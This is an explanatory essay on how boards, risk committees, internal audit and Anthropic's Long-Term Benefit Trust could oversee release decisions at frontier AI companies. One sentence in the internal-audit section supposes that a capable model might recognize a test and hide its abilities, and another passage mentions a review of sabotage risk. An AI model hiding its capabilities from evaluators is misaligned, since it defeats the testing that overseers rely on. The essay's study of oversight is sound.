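# Governance scholars on board risk oversight and independent safety bodies at AI companies

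## What boards do, and why their independence is disputed

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, make safety promises, such as to test a model for dangerous abilities before release and to hold it back if the tests go badly. A company that keeps such a promise can lose months of revenue or its lead over a competitor, and scholars of law, corporate governance and risk management disagree about what could make a company keep it anyway. Much of the disagreement is about the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and is responsible for overseeing the company, and about how independent its members can be of the people they oversee.

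### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors, who together form the board. The board chooses the executives, who run the business. The details depend on where the company is incorporated, which for Anthropic and many other large companies is the US state of Delaware.

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board either manages the company's business or directs those who do. At any sizeable company, it mainly directs. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its corporate law, lists long-term strategy and hiring and firing executives among the board's tasks. A board acts by majority vote and can dismiss the chief executive, refuse to approve a decision, or delegate work to committees of directors. A committee can consist of one director and can exercise nearly all of the board's powers. The main exceptions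 are changing the bylaws and acting on matters that require a shareholder vote. So a board could ordinarily, without asking the shareholders, authorize a risk committee (a standing group of directors who oversee how management handles risk) to stop a model's release.

Courts seldom interfere with board decisions. Under the "business judgment rule", a decision stands even if it proves unwise, so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted with due care and in good faith. The rule protects directors who approve a risky release as well as those who delay a profitable one for good reasons.

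Shareholders with a majority of the votes can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause, although they ordinarily need cause if directors serve staggered terms. If the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, gives one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. A company can therefore use a separate class of shares to prevent its investors from removing part of the board without cause.

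Most shareholders never use their power over the board. Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, describe attempts to replace a board as expensive and rare, and cite a count of 205 campaigns by activist investors in 2019 that together won 76 board seats. Other investors have even less influence where founders hold most of the votes. A group of investors asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, to create a Societal Risk Oversight Committee of its board. The attempt failed, in part because Alphabet's founders, who held a majority of the votes but not of the shares, did not support it.

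A board has the formal power to do almost anything to a chief executive, but it is hard for directors to know when to use it. Many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them, which is why Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) argue in *How to design an AI ethics board* that directors need an independent ally inside the company. Nili and Kastiel (2017), in *Captured Boards*, call this reliance "informational capture". According to the summary of the argument in LexBlog's *How independent are independent directors* (2017), directors lack the time, resources and specialized knowledge to obtain and digest the material a modern board has to judge, so they rely on the executives whose work they are judging.

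Delaware law largely accepts this. A director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers is "fully protected." *The Delaware Way* adds that directors should read such reports critically, but courts step in only for gross negligence, and a company's charter may exempt directors from damages even then. Directors also have a duty of oversight, which requires a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. If they make that effort, directors who hear from the chief executive that a model is safe, see nothing glaringly wrong and vote to release it have probably met their legal duties.

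### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

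The public benefit corporation form gives directors room to refuse money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis says, turning down his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

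Whether the form can compel directors to refuse money depends on who can sue. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is a stake of $20 billion. Once the shares are listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold drops to 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less, and many investors could meet it. Employees, users, people harmed by a model, and charities that share the company's purpose have no standing to enforce the requirement. They may have claims under other laws, such as negligence, but directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit.

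If shareholders do get to court, the test favors the directors, who win if they were informed and disinterested, unless no person of "ordinary, sound judgment" would have approved what they did. The public may not learn how the directors balanced the competing interests, because the company must report on its public benefit only to its stockholders, at least every two years, unless its certificate or bylaws require more. The form therefore does much more to protect a board that wants to keep a costly safety commitment than to make an unwilling board keep one. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

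Among the main frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). According to its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of Anthropic's directors, while a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), though nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to a critics' campaign page, *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).

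Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Meta develops its models in-house. At these companies, the board responsible for the most capable models is also responsible for other businesses, such as search, social networks or rockets. In 2021, the founder of Meta, then called Facebook, had voting control similar to that of Alphabet's founders.

### What "independent" can mean

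An independent director is usually defined as one who has no job at the company and no significant financial or personal tie to it. Stock exchanges publish criteria for independence, but each board decides which of its members meet them, and Nili (2021), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, found that boards tell investors little about how they decided. The board's decision still carries legal weight. When someone challenges a deal between a listed company and one of its insiders, Delaware courts presume that a director the board classed as independent had no stake in the deal, unless the director was a party to it. The challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut this presumption.

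Hill and Nili, in *Independence Reconceived*, doubt that directors who meet current standards behave independently. They cite the lack of any observable effect on companies' finances and the steady flow of corporate scandals. The scandals are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody can count the ones that directors prevented. But the legal definition of independence developed around self-dealing, and a dispute over safety can go wrong for unrelated reasons.

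In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a new model, and the chief executive wants to release it on Monday, a week before a competitor's launch. The safety team has found that the model can be coaxed into helping an amateur break into company networks. The team wants two months to fix this, and the board meets on Thursday.

Suppose first that the directors hold stock options that will be worth far more if the launch goes well. They may hear both sides in full and still think the chief executive's case is stronger than it is, because they lack financial disinterest. The usual definition of independence is meant to exclude such directors, but it excludes fewer than one might expect, because in a public benefit corporation, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over how to balance profit against purpose.

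Suppose a company's directors own nothing in it, but its head of safety reports to the chief executive, who sets that person's pay and can fire them. The board receives a slide about "manageable residual risks". The directors are independent, but they rely on the judgment of someone who answers to management. As a real example of how exposed such a person can be, Cihon and colleagues cite Google's firing of Timnit Gebru, the co-lead of its Ethical AI team, after a disagreement over publishing a paper critical of the company's research on large language models.

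Having the head of safety report only to the board does not settle everything either. The product team might give the safety team an earlier version of the model, from before the last round of training. Even if everyone is honest and has nothing to gain, the board would still know only what management had let through. To get independent information, it needs someone with the right to examine the model and the records directly, such as an outside evaluator or an internal audit team. Risk managers call the result assurance, meaning an independent judgment, for the board or for outsiders, on whether the company's controls work.

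These kinds of independence can conflict. Schuett and colleagues compare ethics boards (panels that promote ethical conduct at a company and are separate from its board of directors) inside and outside the company. Members of an inside panel know whom to ask and learn things sooner, but management or the directors can disband the panel at will, and its members have little protection if they recommend something unwelcome. An outside panel can object more freely but takes longer to learn of problems. Designing a safety body to be as distant from the company as possible therefore risks leaving its members with too little knowledge of what the company is doing.

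### Advising and binding

A safety body's influence also depends on whether its decisions are binding. In the hypothetical case, a panel of disinterested, well-informed experts might tell the chief executive on Friday to wait two months. If the panel can only advise, the chief executive can still release the model on Monday.

Axon, which makes Taser weapons, illustrates both the influence and the limits of an advisory board. Its ethics board advised against selling facial recognition to the police, and management followed the advice. But in 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Schuett and colleagues list resignation among the ways an advisory body can still apply pressure, along with publishing its views and the threat that employees will leave. These methods rely on embarrassment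 or the loss of staff, so they work best on companies that fear either.

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can override the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. The board sits outside Meta, in a trust and a limited liability company. A contract can make an outside board's decisions enforceable, but they note that the board still cannot force the company to comply, and that the worst legal consequence of defiance is liability for breach of contract. They think binding boards are likely to be more effective, and expect many companies to refuse them for that reason.

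A committee of directors can exercise the board's own authority over the executives. If the board has given it power over releases, the chief executive has no right to proceed with a release the committee has blocked. But the full board can withdraw that power, and those who elect the board can replace the directors. An arrangement described as "binding" binds only particular people, so it helps to ask who could undo it and how quickly.

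### From one survey to three positions

Cihon and colleagues described their 2021 paper as, to the best of their knowledge, the first survey of the corporate governance of AI. They sorted those who can influence an AI company into nine types: managers, workers and investors on the inside; and on the outside partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments. (One of the paper's opening statistics, that corporate researchers publish more than academics, was wrong, as GCRI's *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, a summary from the institute where Baum works, acknowledges. The classification does not depend on it.)

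The survey's cases suggest that pressure from these groups does not always work. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone video, and Google withdrew. Hundreds of Amazon employees asked their company to stop selling facial recognition to the police, and around 6,000 asked it to stop using AI for oil extraction. Amazon's management did neither at the time. According to the survey, workers' influence came partly from a shortage of AI talent and could fade. Directors are not among the survey's nine types and appear mainly under investors, as people whom shareholders may replace.

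Later work pays far more attention to boards and the bodies around them, but scholars disagree about what to do with them. Schuett, the survey's second author, leads a group that would borrow board risk committees, internal audit, and the "three lines of defense" from banking. The last of these divides risk duties among those who take risks, those who support and challenge them, and the auditors. The group sees the board's dependence on management for information as the main defect.

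Other scholars start from the fact that directors answer to whoever elects them, so they place their hopes in legal forms and bodies such as Anthropic's trust. The trust holds a special class of shares for electing directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

A third group thinks neither repair will last without rules from outside the company, and takes nuclear power and aviation as its models. But those rules must be enforced strongly enough to change how companies behave. Facebook settled with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2011 over breaches of its own privacy policy, and the violations continued. It settled again in 2019, for $5 billion. Cihon and colleagues put its profit that year at nearly $18.5 billion.

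## The case for risk committees and internal audit

The board in the hypothetical case knew only what management told it. Bank boards have the same problem, and financial firms usually address it by dividing risk duties among "three lines of defense". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed how AI companies could adopt this arrangement.

The origins of the three lines of defense model are unclear. Banking supervisors suggested something similar in 1999, and the first explicit mentions probably date from 2003. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which risk management failures had helped cause. Schuett mostly follows a 2020 version from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association that has an interest in companies employing internal auditors.

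### Who does what

The first line consists of the people who build and sell the product. These are the research leads at a research lab, or the managers of individual AI products at a large technology company. They have to identify risks, estimate their likelihood and severity, reduce them (for example, by restricting who can use a model) and tell the board how much risk remains. One senior executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientist, has ultimate responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between executives because each could then leave the job to the other.

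A risk management team under a chief risk officer makes up most of the second line. Legal and compliance staff also belong to it, under their own chief, as long as they only advise. These teams write policies, train researchers, provide expertise, monitor how well the risk-takers manage risk, and challenge them when they manage it badly. Schuett observes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely think of risk management as their job, and suggests that companies should generally not assign it to them. This is a surprising choice for a frontier developer, whose safety team may understand a model's dangers better than anyone else.

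Internal audit is the third line. In corporate governance the term means a specific team that is independent of management. Its head reports to the board's audit committee, which consists mainly of non-executive directors. The auditors can check whether the company follows the law and its own principles, examine a model or the company's decision-making, or hire outsiders to attack a model and see what the other teams missed. They should also check whether the three lines work. In 2022 most large technology companies had internal auditors, who often neglected AI's risks to society, while the smaller research labs usually had none.

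### One release decision

In the hypothetical case, the chief executive wants to release the model on Monday, the safety team wants two months for a fix, and the board meets on Thursday.

With three lines of defense, the research lead in charge of the model is responsible for its risk and must arrange the tests, decide what fix would be enough, and report what danger would remain. The research lead may want to launch the model as much as the chief executive does.

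The risk team questions this work. It might ask why the research lead considers the remaining risk "manageable", or whether the company has accepted a similar risk before. The lawyers advise on whether the release would break any rules. If the chief risk officer still thinks the launch should wait, they can tell both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so the directors hear a second opinion on Thursday.

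The internal auditors probably won't test the model that week. But if they have already studied how the company tests its models, they may know that the safety team tends to receive a version from before the last round of training. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large the risk is.

Schuett's proposal gives neither the risk team nor the auditors a veto. Only the directors can overrule the chief executive. The arrangement therefore helps a board that would delay a launch if it knew the facts, but it is much less useful if the directors already know them and still want to launch.

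### Schuett's three arguments

Schuett first argues that a clear division of duties would expose gaps in responsibility. Two teams may each assume that the other is handling a risk, or nobody may be responsible for a harm that is spread thinly across society. Against the possible objection that such gaps are rare or minor, Schuett points to moderate and severe cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, but concedes that there are no public data on how many of these cases came from such gaps.

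The second argument, which Schuett (2023) considers one of the best, is that some risk management looks good on paper but fails in practice. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* describes how this could happen with tests for dangerous abilities. A developer may never test for a particular ability, or its laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people running the tests may have built the model and want to release it. A sufficiently capable model might also recognize a test and hide what it can do. Auditors could question the choice of tests, find out what other developers test for, and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results.

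The same paper applies this argument to safety commitments. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test models and respond to dangerous results. Several have promised in these frameworks to pause if their safeguards are inadequate. Because a pause would be extremely costly, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. They may also follow the framework's procedures without taking them seriously. Internal auditors could check for this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading internal documents, which outsiders can rarely do.

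Schuett's third argument is that part-time directors need an ally inside the company. An outside auditor could also inform them, but might lack context or the most sensitive information, and would usually see the company only at one moment. The 2023 paper gives OpenAI as a cautionary example. In November 2023 its directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. They reportedly felt he had withheld information and even lied to them. Some of those directors had to resign after criticism from staff and a public outcry. Schuett doubts that anyone can tell what internal audit would have changed. It might have given the directors documented findings instead of suspicions, but it could not have made the staff side with them.

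The 2023 paper also suggests that internal auditors could take reports from whistleblowers. If an engineer saw a model behaving dangerously and their boss threatened to fire them, the engineer could go to the auditors, who could take the matter to the board without sensitive information leaving the company. Internal auditors do not typically have this role.

This oversight slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can also be in the company's interest, noting that Alphabet lost 9% of its market value, or $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors were reacting to a product that looked bad, and a safety commitment is harder to keep when a dangerous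 product looks excellent.

### Board risk committees and ethics boards

Schuett's case for board risk committees is brief and scattered over several papers. In the 2022 proposal, the chief risk officer reports to the risk committee as well as to the chief executive, while the auditors report to the audit committee. The 2023 paper lists the apparent lack of such committees at frontier developers among their departures from good practice. (OpenAI now has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.)

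A survey gives some support to risk committees and internal audit. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society to rate 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, and 51 responded. Of the 37 who rated the statement on board risk committees, 81.1% agreed that companies should have one. Agreement was 78.9% among the 38 who rated the statement on a chief risk officer, and 86.3% among the 51 who rated the one on an internal audit team. Very few disagreed with any of the three, but only about half strongly agreed, whereas 92.2% strongly agreed that developers should assess a model's risks before releasing it.

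At least 25 of the 51 respondents worked at AI companies, so these employees were not obviously hostile to such oversight. However, the researchers chose people known for work on AI safety and governance, and they acknowledge that future surveys could include experts from aviation or nuclear power. They also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. People can easily agree that a company should have a risk committee when the committee's powers are unspecified.

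An AI ethics board could take on some of the auditors' work, in Schuett's view, if it were independent of management. A company that sets one up has five main choices to make:

- **Responsibilities.** The board might advise the directors, review releases, interpret the company's ethical principles, guard against extreme risks, or even select some of the directors.
- **Legal structure.** It can be part of the company or a separate entity with a contract or special shares.
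- **Membership.** Google shut down one ethics board a week after announcing it, following protests over two of the people it had appointed. Members are more independent if the company cannot remove them for their decisions.
- **Decision-making.** If the voting rules demand too large a majority, or only the company can call a meeting, the board may be unable to act in an emergency.
- **Resources.** A company that pays the board directly can use the money as leverage. Meta reduced this problem by funding its Oversight Board's trust several years in advance.

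Ethics boards mostly support or duplicate the work of other bodies. This takes time and money, though a second check may be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

### The evidence and the critics

Many companies use the three lines of defense model. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said they had adopted it, as did 96% of those at financial institutions. Both surveys asked auditors about their own employers, so the figures may reflect official structures more than the influence of the people in them.

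Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Some evidence supports internal audit by itself. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. Other studies link internal audit to better internal controls and less fraud. This evidence does not show that auditors can judge whether an AI model is safe.

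Schuett offers several explanations for the lack of evidence. Researchers cannot run randomized trials on how companies organize themselves, and companies implement the model so differently that they are hard to compare. (Schuett credits the second explanation to GPT-3, an early AI system from OpenAI.) The scandals and crises that the model failed to prevent count weakly against it, but the companies involved may have implemented it badly. Schuett concludes that AI companies should ask how to make the model work, rather than whether it works. This is sensible advice for a manager, but it makes the model hard to refute, since its supporters can blame any failure on the implementation.

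Critics in finance have raised several objections to the model. Schuett's general reply is that these objections identify real shortcomings but do not discredit the whole model, and that its supporters have improved it over the years. The proposal for AI companies addresses some of the objections better than others.

One objection to the three lines model is that companies reward first-line staff for profits, so those staff neglect risk. The model adds people who may notice the neglect, but leaves it to management or the board to change what the company rewards.

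Critics also say risk teams work too closely with the people they are supposed to challenge, adopt their attitudes, and often lack the expertise to contradict them. Internal audit is supposed to catch this, but management can capture the auditors too. Schuett calls independence an ongoing challenge for every internal audit team and recommends adding outside auditors and independent testers. Few people know both AI and auditing, so auditors could also lack expertise.

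A third complaint is that when several people are in charge, no one is accountable. The 2022 proposal addresses this by making one executive responsible for the risks of research or product development, and the chief risk officer the single point of accountability for the risk management process. Schuett would also rather expand existing risk teams at large companies than create separate ones for AI.

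The most important objection for the hypothetical case is that a risk team may see only what the product team chooses to show it, without realizing this. Auditors with their own access to staff and records can avoid this problem if they know what to ask for and the company doesn't restrict their access. OpenAI's 2023 crisis suggests how much can depend on where overseers get their information, because the directors' complaint was about what the chief executive had told them.

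Some of the critics would add a fourth line of government supervisors and external auditors. Schuett thought in 2022 that extra lines might overcomplicate the model, but argued in the 2023 paper that society should not rely on companies adopting internal audit voluntarily, and that regulation may eventually have to require it. Schuett is therefore closer to those who want outside rules than the emphasis on internal structures suggests.

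### How far practice has moved

The European Union has moved some way toward such a requirement. Its AI Act has no rules on internal audit, but companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code's safety chapter (online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) is for providers of the most advanced models, which the experts who led its drafting assumed would be only about 5 to 15 companies. Under Commitment 8, each signatory must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing severe risks.

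Commitment 8 requires a signatory to decide and document who will assess whether its risk management is adequate, and requires the results to go to the board or an equivalent body, according to Gomez, Buick and colleagues' *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). The signatory can choose how to organize this work and whether to use its own staff or outsiders. A company can also decline to sign and show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with the European Commission due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

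Gomez and colleagues also consider what AI auditors would do in practice, a question Schuett left open. Auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as security and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Auditing decisions is cheapest and disrupts the company least, but it can miss technical failures. The credit bureau Equifax, for example, had documented its risks and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence about its dangers, but it is expensive and the findings go out of date quickly.

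Timing is a serious problem for internal audit. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models have come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release three between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks. In the hypothetical case, a rapid review would take about as long as the safety team wanted for its fix, but the directors had only four days. Audits of how a company tests and approves its models therefore look more useful than a last-minute audit of each model.

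Auditors from an outside firm look more independent than employees, but the company has to share its secrets with them or limit what they can see. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. As an example of limited access, they cite a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about its assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly.

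Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured how much of this appeared in twelve companies' written safety frameworks. They graded each one on 65 criteria, adapted from a risk management framework that three of the researchers had helped write. The median score for risk governance was 20%. The table gives the results for five frontier developers.

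| Company | Risk governance overall | Executive risk officer | Management risk committee | Ability to challenge management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the best, Microsoft, scored 50%. The grades cover published commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse. Alphabet and Microsoft already had internal audit teams in 2022, so a low score can mean that a company left an existing practice out of its framework. A company that combined the best governance commitments of all twelve would have scored 75%. Most of what the graders looked for therefore already existed somewhere in the industry, which supports Schuett's view that developers could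 copy established practice instead of inventing their own.

The details are less encouraging than Anthropic's and OpenAI's relatively high scores. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews risks and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves releases and oversees compliance with the framework, so Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belonged with the decision-makers or with those who challenge them. Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went to this officer and the chief executive, who then shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An internal audit team of the kind Schuett describes would have given the directors a source of information that did not pass through the chief executive.

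## The case for changing who elects the directors

Internal auditors can tell the directors that a model is dangerous, but the directors can still vote to release it. Some lawyers and companies have therefore tried to change whom the directors answer to.

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it argued that directors have an incentive to put investors' financial interests first, because stockholders can elect, remove and sue them and because they are commonly paid in stock. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with the company, but most of the people a dangerous model might harm have no contract with it and no way to charge it for the risk. The directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to consider these people's interests, but the legal form gives them little incentive to do so. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", a group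 of trustees who have no financial interest in the company but can elect most of its board.

John Morley of Yale Law School and David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the law firm Wilson Sonsini explained the legal design of Anthropic's trust in 2023 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Their account describes how the trust should work, and they have a stake in its success because they helped draft the design as Anthropic's outside counsel. They called it "a kind of modest experiment", and Anthropic said it was not yet ready to recommend the trust to others.

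### How the trust works

The trust owns a class of shares, Class T, whose main purpose is to elect directors. At first these shares let the trustees choose one of Anthropic's five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, with a majority guaranteed within four years. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested arrangement, and because it thought a young company works best when few people have a say in running it.

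An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who set it up, who can take the trustees to court. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows trustees to run for a stated goal rather than for beneficiaries. Its goal, like the company's, is to balance profit with the responsible development of AI and the interests of those the company affects. Since there are no beneficiaries to enforce that goal, the trust agreement lets the company do so, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. Members of the public gain no right to sue if the trustees neglect safety.

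Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' part in choosing the first group could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

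Of those five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee in October 2026. The other trustees at that point were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four trustees owns Anthropic stock, which Anthropic (2026) cites as part of their independence. The first group had included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

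The trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. This right lets the trustees avoid the reliance on management that worries Schuett, provided they know what to ask for, but they have no staff of auditors inside the company to tell them.

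### The votes after the share offering

By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the board had seven seats and the trust could fill four of them. The company also created a new share that gives its seven founders control of most other votes. Anthropic's October prospectus describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
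| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The general vote covers most matters put to stockholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, and that they would keep their votes even if they gave away much more. The founders can therefore vote for or against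 a costly delay without being outvoted by investors.

The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

### A dispute over a release

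Suppose the hypothetical dispute over a Monday launch happens at Anthropic, with the board again meeting on Thursday.

The trustees first have to learn of a planned launch. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic must notify them in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This requirement might not cover an ordinary product launch. But if a worried director calls the trustees about one, they can ask for the test results and tell the directors the next day that they favor a delay.

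They probably cannot order one. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important decisions. However, Morley and colleagues mention only a right to advance notice, and Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy.

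The board might not make release decisions either. Frazier saw no explicit requirement in the prospectus that executives leave those decisions to the directors. The directors could still insist on deciding, since Delaware law puts them in charge of the executives.

If they do, the four directors chosen by the trust can outvote the other three, but only when all four seats are filled. In early October 2026, one of the four had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: the chief executive, Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The certificate of incorporation then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless the vote involved a conflict of interest, so he could have approved the launch if the board had split 3–3 on Thursday.

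The trustees can also remove their directors if those directors support the launch. Delaware law generally lets stockholders act in writing without a meeting, and the trust is the only holder of its class. Unless Anthropic's certificate requires more, trustees who agreed could probably remove a director within a day. Finding a good replacement takes longer. Kreps's seat had been empty for about five months, and the trust had earlier been slow to fill vacancies among its own members, which *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, another LessWrong post, criticized. If the trustees removed their directors without replacing them, the remaining directors would gain influence.

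So the trust is unlikely, with four days' notice, to stop a launch that its own directors support. It has more influence before a dispute, because it can choose directors who take safety seriously and who know they may lose their seats if they don't. Anthropic expected the trustees to work this way, and its announcement described them as dealing with long-range questions, such as whether executives have good reason to test models for catastrophic risks before racing to market.

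A board committee could act faster. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust fills both of their seats. If the board gave the committee power over releases, as Delaware law allows, these two directors could stop the launch on Friday. This would combine the trust with the kind of risk committee that Schuett recommends.

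### Who can override the trustees

This assumes that the trustees keep their power. Under the terms Morley, Berger and Simmerman described in 2023, the trustees and stockholders could agree to change the trust. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this second route a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong. The required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power.

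Zach Stein-Perlman, who scrutinizes AI companies' safety practices, objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that outsiders could not assess the failsafe without knowing how large the supermajority had to be. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to form one.

The share offering weakened both parts of this objection. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus, so the terms are no longer private. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which ordinarily have no votes. In any decision made by the general vote, investors cannot reach even a simple majority if the founders vote against them.

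But the founders may be able to override the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that they can do so together with the employees. Stokel-Walker describes changing the structure as very difficult because several parties must agree. That may be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because the founders and employees work at the same company, depend on its success, and could easily take the same side in a dispute with the trustees. Stein-Perlman was right to worry about an override, but it now looks more likely to come from inside the company than from Amazon or Google.

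The founders' control could also lapse. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote their Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A stockholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. But public investors would then control the general vote, and the original worry about profit-motivated stockholders would return.

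After the Class F share disappears, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The staggered terms could also limit the trustees, who might need cause to remove a director before a term ends, unless the certificate provides otherwise.

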